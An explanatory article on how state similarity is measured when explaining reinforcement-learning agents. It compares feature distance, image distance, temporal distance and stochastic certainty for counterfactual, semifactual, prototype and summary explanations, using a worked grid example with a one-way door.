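# State similarity for explanations in reinforcement learning

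## Comparison states and what similarity is for

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to carry out a task that takes many steps. Methods for explaining such agents often compare the situation in which the agent made a puzzling decision, called the explained state, with another situation, called the comparison state. The comparison state may be a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently, or a very different one in which it would have done the same. State similarity is the rule that determines which states count as near to the explained state and which as far, and therefore which of perhaps millions of candidates a person sees.

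Several of these explanations come from supervised learning, where a model makes a single prediction from a single input, such as whether to grant a loan, and "similar" usually means having similar input values. Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that this meaning does not carry over to tasks with many steps. Two chess positions can differ by one piece and still be many moves apart, or there may be no sequence of moves from one to the other. There is less agreement on what should replace this meaning. Candidates include the number of actions between two states, the difference between the histories that produced them, the probability that the agent travels from one to the other, the distance between their representations in the agent's neural network, and the similarity of what happens afterwards.

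### States, actions and rewards

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a board or the speed and position of every nearby car. In each state the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. The step from one state to the next is a transition. In some environments the same action in the same state always has the same result, while in others the next state is random, with a probability for each possible outcome. A trajectory is the sequence of states the agent passes through, often written together with its actions and rewards. An episode is one complete run of the task.

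The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. It assigns to each state either one action or a probability for each action. Training aims at a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole run, with later rewards usually counting for less. If the rewards after some moment are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the return from that moment is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. A Q-value is slightly more specific: the expected return if the agent takes one given action now, whether or not the policy recommends it, and follows the policy from then on. Q-values therefore put a price on mistakes, and several explanation methods rely on them for that reason.

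In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy. The network may have millions of parameters, and nobody can read the reason for a decision from them, so people want explanations from outside the network.

### A grid with a one-way door

A small example makes the notions of similarity easier to compare. An agent moves on a 5×5 grid. Cells are written (column, row), with columns counted from the left and rows from the bottom. A wall runs between columns 2 and 3. Its only door is in row 5, and the agent can pass through it only from left to right. The goal is the cell (5,1), in the bottom right corner. Entering it gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other rewards are 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

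At each step the agent can move one cell up, down, left or right, or press a switch. A move into the wall or the outer edge leaves it where it is. The switch only changes the colour of the whole picture, from lit to dark or back. A state consists of the agent's cell and whether the picture is lit or dark, which makes 50 states in all. The environment is deterministic.

The policy moves right whenever that shortens the route to the goal, and otherwise vertically. It never presses the switch, and it does the same in the dark as in the light:

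| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 5 | right | right, through the door | right | right | down |
| Row 4 | right | up | right | right | down |
| Row 3 | right | up | right | right | down |
| Row 2 | right (T) | up | right | right | down |
| Row 1 | right | up (P) | right (Q) | right | goal |

In cell (4,1), next to the goal, moving right earns the reward at once, so the Q-value of "right" is 1. If the agent presses the switch instead, the policy then moves right and collects the reward one step later, which reduces the Q-value to 0.9. Moving up or left delays the reward by two steps, so each has a Q-value of 0.81.

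Four states will come up again and again.

- P is the cell (2,1) with the light on. It lies at the foot of the wall, on the left side, and the agent moves up, towards the door.
- Q is (3,1), also lit. It lies just across the wall from P, in the same row as the goal, and the agent moves right. (The letter is a coincidence. Q is a place, and a Q-value is always called a Q-value.)
- T is (1,2), lit, on the same side of the wall as P. The agent moves right here too, though it is heading for the door and not yet for the goal.
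- P-dark is P with the light off. The agent moves up, exactly as in P, but every part of the picture has a different colour.

### Explanations that need a second state

Suppose someone watching the agent at P asks why it goes up instead of right, when the goal is to the right. One possible answer is a counterfactual explanation, which shows a state where the agent would have gone right. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes a counterfactual instance as one that is as similar as possible to the original but produces the desired outcome. The counterfactual is then the state at the smallest distance from the explained state, among all states in which the agent takes the other action.

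The condition on the action is called validity, and it is easy to check by running the policy. Q and T are both valid, so which one the questioner sees depends only on the distance. The choice matters because Q suggests that the wall is the obstacle, while T suggests only that an agent further to the left still has some way to go before it turns upwards.

Gajcin points out that a rejected loan applicant learns more from a successful application with a slightly higher salary than from one with a far higher salary. When two cases are nearly identical, the few remaining differences are likely to explain the different outcomes. If the cases differ in twenty ways, the reader cannot tell which difference mattered. Explanations that use close comparisons are rare in reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and lists only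 five that explain an action with a counterfactual state.

A semifactual explanation keeps the outcome and changes the circumstances. "Even if the light had been off, the agent would still have gone up" is a semifactual about P, with P-dark as the comparison state. A semifactual is valid if the agent takes the same action in both states. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) introduced the first algorithms that search for such states in reinforcement learning. According to the paper, one family of methods in supervised learning takes the farthest instance with the same outcome, and another first finds a counterfactual and then stops just before the point where the decision would change.

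People draw different conclusions from counterfactuals and semifactuals. Gajcin recounts an experiment by the psychologists McCloy and Byrne about a man who had an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. Participants judged his choice to be more of a cause if they read that another dessert would have spared him, and less of one if they read that he would have reacted to the banana split as well. Readers can thus use a semifactual to see which differences they can disregard, and a larger difference lets them disregard more.

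Choosing the farthest state is still too crude a rule, because direction matters as well as distance. Gajcin and colleagues observe that "even if your income were twice as high, you would still be rejected" is a strong argument, while an applicant learns almost nothing from the same sentence about a lower income, even though both incomes may be equally far from the real one. They also want the semifactual to be close in time, since a farmer gains little from hearing that more watering ten years ago would not have changed this year's yield. No single distance can measure both how much a semifactual differs from the real state and how close it is in time.

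Prototype explanations compare the explained state with a small, fixed set of typical states. *ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this approach on an agent that plays Super Mario. When Mario stands in front of a pipe and the agent jumps to the right, ProtoX displays stored scenes in which the agent did the same, such as a jump over a hole. Each scene adds evidence for an action in proportion to its similarity to the current scene. The method needs a graded similarity for each stored state, not just the identity of the nearest one, because it adds the similarities up. ProtoX turns a distance d into a similarity of exp(−0.05d), which is 1 at distance 0 and approaches 0 as the distance grows.

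Ragodos and colleagues want their distance to place states that look alike close together, because users will otherwise distrust the explanation. They also want states from the same scenario to be close, meaning states where the agent takes the same action for similar reasons. These aims can conflict, since a pipe and a hole can belong to the same scenario but look different. The grid also has the opposite problem. The agent moves right in both T and Q, but it is heading for the door in one and the goal in the other, so the two states are not the same scenario. A method that allows only one example per action would have to use one state to represent both. The method in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) does select one prototype per action. It chooses the prototype automatically from states the agent visited, whereas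 an earlier system relied on people to choose the examples.

A summary of behaviour shows a handful of moments from the agent's episodes to give a viewer an idea of the whole policy, rather than explaining a single state. The best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, ranks states by importance, which Gajcin defines as the highest Q-value in the state minus the lowest. In the cell (4,1) that is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The importance is the same with the light off, because the light doesn't affect the rewards. If some episodes begin with the light off, a ranking by importance alone may fill two places in a short summary with the same situation.

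Such repetition is a problem because viewers can take in only a few demonstrations, and their conclusions about a policy depend heavily on which ones they see, as *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) notes from earlier experiments. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore adds a similarity check, which uses the distance between states to keep the selection varied. Other summaries use distance to group states. Saulières describes a method that divides the states into clusters and displays one representative state, with its action, for each. The choice of distance then determines whether lit and dark versions of a cell count as repeats, and a distance that compares colours would count them as different.

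### Metrics, pseudometrics and quasimetrics

In mathematics a distance in the full sense is a metric. It assigns to any two states x and y a number d(x,y) that is never negative, and it meets four conditions:

1. The distance from a state to itself is 0.
2. Two different states are never at distance 0.
3. The distance is the same in both directions: d(x,y) = d(y,x).
4. A detour is never shorter than the direct way: d(x,z) ≤ d(x,y) + d(y,z). This is the triangle inequality.

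Straight-line distance on a map satisfies all four. Many useful notions of similarity between states do not, and they fail in two main ways.

A pseudometric drops the second condition, so different states can be at distance 0. For example, a distance that depends only on the column puts (4,2) and (4,5) at distance 0, which is desirable unless the row matters. Pseudometrics also arise whenever a neural network converts states into vectors and a method measures the straight-line distance between those vectors, because the network can give two different states the same vector.

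A quasimetric drops the third condition, so the distance from one state to another may be longer than the distance back, as in a town with one-way streets. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a distance because getting from a state s to a state g can be a completely different task from getting from g to s. "The state closest to P" is then ambiguous, so a method has to specify whether it measures from the explained state to the comparison state or the other way round.

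Papers differ on whether a quasimetric must satisfy the second condition. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) reserves distance 0 for identical states. *Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2025) requires only that every state be at distance 0 from itself. Its proposed formula for comparing two vectors subtracts the second from the first, replaces every negative entry with 0, and takes a weighted average of the largest entry and the mean entry. With equal weights, the distance from (1,0) to (0,0) is ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = ¾. In the other direction, the only nonzero difference is negative, so the distance is 0 even though the points differ, and the function does not meet the stricter definition. The looser definition suits learned distances better, because a trained network may assign distance 0 to different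 states.

Steccanella and colleagues suggest using a measure of similarity between states to carry experience over from one part of an environment to another, group equivalent states, and guide an agent towards a goal. They did not design their distance for explanations. In the uses they list, a distance is good if it helps the agent learn, whether or not it helps a person who sees two states side by side understand the agent.

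## Similarity of features and images, and where it fails

A standard way to find a counterfactual in supervised learning is to compare features, the values that describe each case. The first methods for explaining reinforcement-learning agents with counterfactual states adopted this approach with few changes.

### The recipe from supervised learning

Suppose a model f gives an input x an unwelcome output, and someone would like to see an input x′ that gets the output y′ instead. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell search for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

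λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the model's output for x′ is close to y′, and the second is small when x′ is close to x. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second, and the search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The distance d determines which of many possible answers is chosen. Wachter and colleagues suggest the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two inputs' features. They divide each difference by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much that feature usually varies, so that a salary in thousands does not outweigh an age in years. Squaring the differences instead would favour many small changes, because two changes of one unit give a distance of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single change of two units gives 4. Under L1 both give 2, so the search can put the whole change into the feature that moves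 the output most.

One example is a student with a grade average of 3.1 and a score of 39 on the law school admission test. The squared distance gave a counterfactual student with an average of 3.0 and a score of 34. The L1 distance gave the same score but kept the average at 3.1. In another run, which treated race (0 or 1 in the data) as an ordinary number, the squared distance produced a student with a race of 0.2.

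Later methods add terms to the sum, partly to rule out such impossible people. Most use some version of three properties. Proximity is the closeness of x′ to x, usually in L1 distance. Sparsity is the number of features that differ. Closeness to the data measures whether x′ resembles real cases. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) calculate it as the average distance from x′ to its five nearest training examples. Some papers report the distance as "proximity", so lower is better, while others subtract it from 1, so higher is better. Gajcin and Dusparic found no agreed way to measure proximity, which makes the methods hard to compare.

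### FACE and the realistic path

A counterfactual can do well on all three properties and still be useless. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told that the application would have succeeded with double the salary. Many people earn that much, but this applicant would probably have to acquire new skills first. The paper's method, also called FACE, therefore looks for a counterfactual that can be reached by a realistic path.

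FACE treats every training example as a point and links two points if they lie within a chosen distance of each other. Each link's weight is its length multiplied by a penalty that is higher where data is sparse. In one experiment the penalty was −log p, where p is the estimated density of the data at the link's midpoint. With natural logarithms, a link of length 1 has a weight of 0.69 where the density is 0.5 and 3.0 where it is 0.05, so a path through the denser region has a lower total weight even if it is four times as long. The user sets a minimum density and a minimum confidence for the model's prediction. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the path with the lowest total weight to an example that meets both thresholds and has the desired outcome. A conditions function removes links that represent impossible changes, such as a person becoming younger.

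Poyiadzi and colleagues illustrate the result with four candidates. The nearest one lies in a region with hardly any data. Another gets a confident prediction but is just as isolated. A third lies in a crowded region, but a gap separates it from the original. They prefer the fourth, which is further away than the third, because an unbroken band of examples connects it to the original.

FACE rests on the hypothesis that a person can act on a counterfactual if a path of intermediate training examples leads to it, which *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) states explicitly. But each link on that path joins two different people who resemble each other, and doesn't record anyone moving from one position to the next. When Poyiadzi and colleagues applied FACE to images of handwritten digits, the path from a zero to an eight ran through a series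 of other zeros, each a separate drawing.

If the data consist of the grid's 50 states and FACE links all states that differ by 1, it links P to Q even though a wall separates them. The conditions function could remove this link, but only if someone first supplied the rules of the environment. Each link left in the graph would then represent a possible transition instead of similarity between states.

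### The argument against feature distance

Gajcin and Dusparic reject feature distance for reinforcement learning in five steps:

1. A counterfactual should show people how to get a different outcome, so there must be a way to reach it from the explained state.
2. In supervised learning the examples are independent of one another. Nothing in the task determines which example can turn into which, so most work lets proximity stand in for reachability.
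3. In reinforcement learning, transitions connect the states. The environment determines whether a sequence of actions leads from one state to another, and how long it is.
4. Two states with almost identical features can be many actions apart, or have no sequence of actions between them.
5. Proximity is therefore not an acceptable substitute for reachability.

The third and fourth steps are hard to dispute. The second slightly overstates how well supervised learning does, since the mortgage applicant shows that proximity is a poor substitute there too. But a table of loan applications contains no better information, whereas the rules of a reinforcement-learning environment determine the right answer.

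The first step is the weakest, and Gajcin later abandoned it. If a self-driving car crashes, "a lower speed would have prevented the crash" may be true and good advice, but it doesn't explain why the agent was driving so fast. The agent may have misjudged the gap or expected the car in front to keep moving quickly. Following the advice would also mean taking actions that the agent would not have chosen, so the advice describes some other policy. Gajcin still requires a connection through actions, but now because the comparison state might otherwise be a situation that the agent would never meet, such as a chess position without kings, and would then misrepresent the agent's behaviour.

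Gajcin and Dusparic's own chess example is less obviously absurd. They used FACE to find a position in which moving a piece from c4 to c8 would have been best. The result looks very much like the original position, but no sequence of legal moves leads from one to the other. FACE requires a path between the two positions, but the path it used connected similar positions rather than following legal moves.

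In Gajcin's farming example, a farmer asks why an AI system predicts a poor tomato harvest, and the system answers that beans would have done better. This answer changes only one feature, but the farmer chose the crop early on, so everything since then would have gone differently. "If you had watered more yesterday" departs from the real course of events much later, and Gajcin considers it more informative about the agent's reasoning. That is plausible if the question is about how the agent has managed the tomatoes, but less so if the farmer wants to know what the system has learned about crops.

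Feature distance fails in the same way on the grid. Each state can be described by its column, its row and the light, with 1 for lit and 0 for dark. P is then (2,1,1) and Q is (3,1,1), so their L1 distance is 1 and only one feature differs. T is (1,2,1), which is at distance 2 from P and differs in two features. The supervised recipe therefore ranks Q above T, although Q is on the other side of the wall, nine actions from P, and T is only two actions from P. The recipe also cannot separate Q from the lit cell (1,1), where the agent also moves right, because that cell is at distance 1 too, although it is just one step left of P.

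The opposite mistake appears when the agent sees a picture instead of three numbers. Suppose the picture consists of 25 coloured squares. Moving the agent from P to Q changes two of them, the square it leaves and the square it enters. Switching off the light changes all 25. If distance is the number of squares that change, P-dark is further from P than any lit state is, even though one press of the switch leads there. With the three numbers, P-dark is (2,1,0), at distance 1 from P, so changing only the description takes the distance between the same two states from very small to as large as possible.

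### Drawing a counterfactual picture

Agents that play Atari games, a common test for explanation methods, choose their actions based on images. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) generates counterfactual images for these agents with an image-translation technique that can turn a horse into a zebra without changing the background. The method groups game screens by the action the agent takes in them. To explain why the agent went left and not right, it translates the screen from the "left" group into the "right" group.

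Two neural networks learn this together. The generator receives a screen and an action and produces a new screen. The discriminator estimates whether a screen is real and which action the agent would take in it. Training combines three penalties:

- The adversarial loss is high if the discriminator can tell the generated screen from a real one.
- The classification loss is high if the discriminator does not assign the generated screen to the desired action.
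- The reconstruction loss compares pixels. The generator translates a screen into the other group and back again, and the loss is the L1 distance between the result and the original. It discourages changes that have nothing to do with the action.

None of these penalties depends on the environment's transitions. A generator that has to produce "right" from P could place the agent across the wall in Q or one step to the left in (1,1), and either picture would differ from the original in two squares.

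The training screens also need to be chosen carefully. Huber and colleagues had the agent take a random action 20% of the time to reach more varied situations, then discarded the screens with random actions. They also removed duplicates and evened out the number of screens per action. Without these steps, validity for one Pacman agent fell from 59% to 45%.

Across three Pacman agents and two Space Invaders agents, 46% to 70% of the screens that GANterfactual-RL generated made the agent take the intended action. The rate was 17% to 28% for an earlier method by Olson and colleagues, which works through the agent's internal representation. On proximity, where 1 means an identical picture, GANterfactual-RL scored between 0.995 and 0.998, and the earlier method never scored below 0.992. Proximity is of little use for choosing between pictures, because the earlier method scored this high even though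 it altered about two thirds of the pixel values in the Pacman screens.

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, give the generator a saliency map, which marks the pixels with the most influence on the agent's decision, and penalise changes elsewhere. For one highway-driving agent, every generated picture produced the intended action, compared with 74% for GANterfactual-RL, and the share of altered pixels fell from 80% to 58%. The improvement was much smaller in Pacman, where the share of pictures producing the intended action stayed between 39% and 43%. Samadi and colleagues did not test the pictures on people. Their method weights the pixels more sensibly, but it still measures a distance between pictures, so it would still not account for the wall in the grid.

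### What an unreachable state can reveal

Someone who wants to understand an agent but not correct it may not care whether one state can be reached from the other. Huber and colleagues give an example from Pacman in which the agent does not take the fastest path to a pill, and a viewer cannot tell whether it is avoiding a ghost or has failed to recognise the path. In a counterfactual screen without the ghost, the agent takes the fastest path. This suggests that it was avoiding the ghost, whether or not any sequence of moves leads from the first screen to the second.

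Generated images can also reveal what an agent fails to see. One of the Space Invaders agents could not see the laser cannon at the bottom of the screen. In the examples Huber and colleagues show, GANterfactual-RL altered the cannon for the normal agent but left it unchanged for the flawed one. This works because the method changes the parts of the image that the agent responds to, and it does not depend on whether the generated state is reachable.

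The same is true on the grid if the question is why the agent moves right in Q and not up. The nearest state in which it moves up is P, which it can't reach from Q because the door is one-way. Comparing the two states still shows that the agent behaves differently on the two sides of the wall.

Huber and colleagues' user study partly supports the objection. They showed 81 people five game situations for each of three Pacman agents and asked which objects mattered most to each agent's strategy. People who saw only the original screens scored 0.80 out of 3 on average, while those who also saw GANterfactual-RL's pictures scored 1.65. The pictures helped even though the states they showed were not guaranteed to be reachable. But they did not make people better at choosing the right agent for a given goal, such as surviving longer, or more satisfied with the explanations, and some people complained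 about visual artefacts. The study had no group that saw reachable states, so it does not show whether those would have worked better.

The objection therefore shows that a route from the explained state should not be a general requirement, but some pictures are still unacceptable. P cannot be reached from Q, but it is an ordinary state that the agent passes through whenever it starts in the bottom left corner. A chess position without kings cannot be reached from any legal game. The policy network will still produce a move for it, but training has not shaped that move, so it may reveal little about the agent's decisions in real games. Pictures can also fail to lead to the intended action. This happened with 30% to 54% of GANterfactual-RL's pictures, depending on the agent, and a viewer cannot tell which ones failed without running the policy.

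### Keeping a summary varied

The route between two states matters even less for a summary of behaviour, because the states are supposed to show separate situations. In the basic version of the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm (Amir and Amir, 2018), once the summary is full, a new state is added if it is more important than the least important state already there. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead finds the state in the summary that is most similar to the new one, compares only those two, and replaces the old state if the new one is more important. A moderately important state can then stay in the summary as long as no similar state is more important.

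Amir and Amir leave the choice of distance open and suggest Euclidean distance where a list of features describes each state. A poor choice can cause the repetition that the distance is meant to prevent. Suppose a summary of the grid has room for two states and already contains the lit cell (4,1), with an importance of 0.19, and the dark cell (3,1), with 0.171. The agent then reaches the dark version of (4,1), which also has an importance of 0.19. A distance that compares only cells matches this state with the lit (4,1), and the summary stays the same because the new state is no more important. A distance between pictures matches it with the dark (3,1), which is less important, so the new state replaces it and the summary shows the cell (4,1) twice, once lit and once dark.

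Variety helps people when the distance measure is reasonable. In an experiment with 48 participants, Amir and Amir showed summaries of Pacman agents, each consisting of five short clips, and asked participants which of two agents should play on their behalf. In the hardest comparison, between agents with 200 and 400 episodes of training, the odds of picking the better agent were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version. The two easier comparisons showed no significant difference. The Pacman agents used seven high-level features instead of raw pixels, so the people who chose those features had already decided much of what could count as similar.

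### Do the metrics match people's judgements?

Proximity and sparsity are popular partly because researchers can compute them without collecting human judgments. Liedeker and colleagues tested whether these measures agree with people's judgments of explanations. They generated counterfactuals for three supervised models, which predicted whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is and whether a patient has heart disease. They had 167 participants rate 85 of these counterfactuals. Each received about 24 sets of ratings, on whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

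Over all 85, proximity, sparsity and closeness to the data each had a correlation between -0.1 and 0.1 with the combined rating. Of the seven metrics in the study, only the trust score, which measures how much nearer a counterfactual lies to its predicted class than to any other, had a significant correlation, of 0.31. The results also differed between datasets. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes in the mushroom data but more comprehensive explanations in the obesity data. They found no significant relationship in the heart disease data.

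Liedeker and colleagues also tried all 127 possible combinations of the metrics with five kinds of predictive model. On average, even the best kind predicted the ratings less well than guessing the mean rating every time. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, and all the counterfactuals came from a single generation method. It also measured opinions rather than understanding, and the two had diverged among Huber and colleagues' Pacman viewers. Still, the metrics predicted ratings poorly even for supervised models, the setting for which researchers designed proximity and sparsity. The participants judged single predictions from tables of features, so they did not have to consider whether an agent's actions could lead from one case to another.

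## Counting actions between states: temporal distance and reachability

A distance based on the environment's transitions depends on what an agent can do rather than on the chosen description of a state. The simplest such distance counts the actions between two states.

### The shortest sequence of actions

A state g is reachable from a state s if some sequence of actions leads from s to g. The forward temporal distance from s to g is the length of the shortest such sequence, or infinity if there is none. Researchers studying agents that learn to reach goals often call this distance the minimum action distance.

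On the grid, the shortest route from P to Q is four moves up, one through the door and four down, so the temporal distance is 9. The distance from Q to P is infinite because the door is one-way. Temporal distance is therefore a quasimetric and not a metric. It satisfies the triangle inequality because a route from P to the door followed by one from the door to Q is a route from P to Q, and the shortest route can't be longer than that.

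Counting actions changes the ranking of answers to the question of why the agent goes up in P rather than right. The lit cell (1,1) is one action away from P, T is two, the cell at the door (2,5) is four and Q is nine. Feature distance ranked (1,1) and Q equally.

The nearest state may not be the best answer, though. Cell (1,1) shows only that the agent still moves right one column further from the wall. The cell at the door, in the same column as P, shows that the agent moves right once there is an opening. That is closer to what the questioner wanted to know, but the cell ranks third because temporal distance measures how soon the agent could reach a state, not how much the state explains.

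A method that accepts only reachable states could not answer the earlier question of why the agent moves right in Q and not up, because the agent moves up only in states on the other side of the one-way door.

The count also depends on how often the agent acts. Steccanella and colleagues note that their distance counts decision steps, not physical time. If a driving agent makes ten decisions per second instead of five, the same lane change takes about twice as many actions. When actions vary in duration, they suggest adding up the durations instead of counting each action as 1.

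### When an action can fail

Suppose the door opens on only one try in four, and the agent stays where it is when a try fails. The shortest sequence from P to Q still has nine actions, because the door may open the first time. Steccanella and colleagues define the minimum action distance as the smallest number of steps after which the agent has any chance of being in the target state, so in a random environment it is a lower bound on the number of steps needed. The distance stays the same when probabilities change, as long as the same transitions remain possible, which they see as an advantage. For someone reading an explanation it is a drawback, because Q would still be "nine actions away" if the door opened only once in a thousand tries.

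The expected hitting time is the average number of actions until the agent first arrives. Write h(s) for the expected hitting time from s to a fixed target g, and Pr(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Then h(g) = 0, and for every other state

h(s) = 1 + minₐ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · h(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The agent spends one action and then faces the expected time from wherever it ends up. At the door, the best action is to try to go through. One time in four this leads to (3,5), which is four actions from Q, and otherwise the agent is back where it started:

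h = 1 + ¼ · 4 + ¾ · h

This gives h = 8. Adding the four moves from P up to the door makes 12.

The minimum in the equation assumes that the agent always takes the best action for reaching g. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* stresses that an expected number of steps always depends on a policy, which may be the best one for reaching the target or the one the agent actually follows. On the grid, the expected number of steps to Q differs extremely between these two policies, because the agent's own policy continues right after the door and never visits Q.

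Gajcin argues for taking chance into account with the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that more disposable income would have led to approval. The applicant could get that income with a single action, playing the lottery, but would probably have to play many times. The higher-income state is therefore much further away than one action suggests. If one ticket in a million wins, the shortest sequence of actions is one ticket, but the expected hitting time is a million tickets.

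Expected hitting time has a weakness of its own: it is infinite whenever there is any chance of never arriving. A discounted distance avoids this. If T is the number of actions until arrival, take the average of γᵀ, counting 0 for runs that never arrive, and then the negative logarithm. The distance in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* works in essentially this way. With γ = 0.9, each step that is certain to succeed adds 0.105, so dividing by 0.105 turns the result back into a number of steps. For the route from P to Q, the three measures compare as follows:

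| Behaviour of the door | Shortest sequence | Expected hitting time | Discounted distance, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Opens on one try in four | 9 | 12 | 11.5 |
| Opens on the first try with probability ¼, otherwise jams for good | 9 | infinite | 22.2 |

Of the three measures, only the discounted distance gives each of the three doors a different, finite number. It is also the hardest to explain to a layperson.

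### Stochastic certainty

Gajcin's methods instead use the length of the action sequence alone as the temporal distance and account for chance with a separate measure, stochastic certainty. For an explained state x, a sequence of actions A and a desired action a′, stochastic certainty is the probability that the agent chooses a′ in the state it reaches after carrying out A from x.

The nine actions from P lead to Q only if the door opens, which happens on one try in four. In Q, the agent moves right. If the door stays shut, the four moves down bring the agent back to P, where it moves up. The stochastic certainty of this sequence for "right" is therefore 0.25.

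Expected hitting time assumes an agent that notices the closed door and tries again, whereas stochastic certainty assumes that the agent carries out the sequence blindly. The two also differ because stochastic certainty concerns the outcome rather than arrival in one particular state. This matters if the sequence contains two attempts to go right instead of one. If the door opens on the first try, the second "right" takes the agent on to (4,5), and it ends in (4,1). If the door opens on the second try, the agent ends in Q. It moves right in both cells, so the certainty rises to 7/16, or about 0.44, but only 3/16 of the runs end in Q.

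This affects one of Gajcin's own examples, in which a medical system explains why a patient is still in hospital after an unsuccessful treatment. The treatment had a 10% chance of full recovery and a 50% chance of moderate recovery. Gajcin wants the explanation to show the moderately recovered patient, because showing full recovery would give a false idea of how well the treatment works. But the system would discharge the patient in both cases, and the formula gives both the same score, 0.6, because it scores the sequence of actions and applies that score to every state the sequence reaches. To prefer the more typical patient, a method would also need the probability of reaching each state.

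The methods estimate the probability of success by running the sequence repeatedly in a simulator and counting successes. The experiments used ten runs per sequence, which is too few to reliably tell a certainty of 0.5 from one of 0.6. The original paper, *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023), first defines stochastic certainty as 1 minus the probability of success but later calculates it as the share of successes, so an implementation based on that paper could reverse the measure. The thesis defines it as the probability of success. The 2023 paper also uses "reachability" for the number of actions, which the thesis calls "temporal distance".

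### Five requirements for a counterfactual

Temporal distance and stochastic certainty each measure one of five requirements that Gajcin sets for counterfactuals in reinforcement learning. Each has a rough counterpart in supervised learning:

| Requirement | What it asks of the comparison state | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The desired outcome holds there | Validity |
| Reachability | Actions lead there from the explained state or from an earlier state in the agent's history | Actionability, which forbids changes to features such as country of birth |
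| Recency | It takes few actions to get there | Proximity and sparsity |
| Plausibility | The agent's own policy could lead there | Plausibility, meaning likeness to the training data |
| Certainty of outcome | The desired outcome is likely despite chance events | Robustness, meaning that the outcome survives small changes |

The correspondence is loose, and Gajcin elsewhere also matches reachability with closeness to the data. Temporal distance measures recency, which is named after the psychological finding that people imagining how things could have gone differently tend to change the most recent events. When the comparison state belongs to an alternative past, Gajcin counts only the actions from the point where the two histories diverge.

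Two requirements from supervised learning are no longer needed. The first is causality, which rules out impossible combinations, such as an applicant who has gained education without getting older. An agent's actions already obey the rules of the environment, so any state they lead to is possible. The second is actionability in its usual sense. Gajcin accepts "if it had been warmer, the agent would have advised less watering" although neither the agent nor the farmer controls the weather, because it shows how temperature affects the agent's decisions.

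Certainty of outcome is a weaker replacement for robustness than the table suggests, because it concerns what happens on the way to the comparison state rather than around it. A state can be certain but not robust if the agent is sure to reach it but only slightly prefers the desired action there, so that a tiny change to the state would reverse the choice.

In practice, Gajcin's algorithms also apply a stricter test than the definition of reachability, because they consider only action sequences up to a fixed length, the horizon. The horizon was five actions in the four standard test environments, so a search from P would never find Q, even though Q is reachable. Gajcin says the horizon should depend on the task, because a few steps may be enough to explain a car crash, while explaining a medical decision may require going back months or years.

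### Does a short route make feature distance unnecessary?

In their earlier survey, Gajcin and Dusparic wanted proximity to cover time as well as features, and they kept sparsity as a separate property. The thesis drops both from the list of requirements, arguing that they can mislead. *RACCER* explains that a method that requires similar features may reject a state only a few actions away because of a change that the agent doesn't control and that doesn't affect its choice.

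This is a good argument against using feature distance to decide how far away a state is. But feature distance was also used to keep the comparison readable. A person who sees two states side by side doesn't know in advance which differences had no effect.

In the grid, the agent can reach T from P in two actions, by moving left and then up. It can also reach the dark version of (1,1) in two actions, by moving left and pressing the switch. It moves right in both states, and if the door always works, both have a stochastic certainty of 1. The picture of T differs from the picture of P in two squares, while the dark picture differs in all 25. A viewer who sees the dark picture could easily conclude that the agent goes right because the light is off. Temporal distance rates the two states as equally good, but T, which does not mislead the viewer, has the lower count of changed squares.

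Larger environments make this worse, because many things change at every step whatever the agent does. In Gajcin's highway task, the agent observes 30 features, including the position and speed of its own car and of the four nearest others. Every moving car changes position after a single action, so even when the comparison state is only one step earlier, the viewer can't tell whether the agent chose a different action because of the car ahead, the car behind or its own speed.

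Feature distance is therefore still useful when the route is short. A sensible way to combine the two distances would be to set a limit on temporal distance and then choose the state within that limit that has the fewest visible changes. The second step may help only a little, since participants in Liedeker and colleagues' study did not consistently prefer explanations with fewer changes. Adding the two distances together would be less sensible, because an unreachable state could then be chosen for looking similar.

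For semifactuals, the preference is reversed. A state that is a short route away but looks very different, as P-dark does from P, makes a strong "even if" explanation.

### Why exact counts are out of reach in large environments

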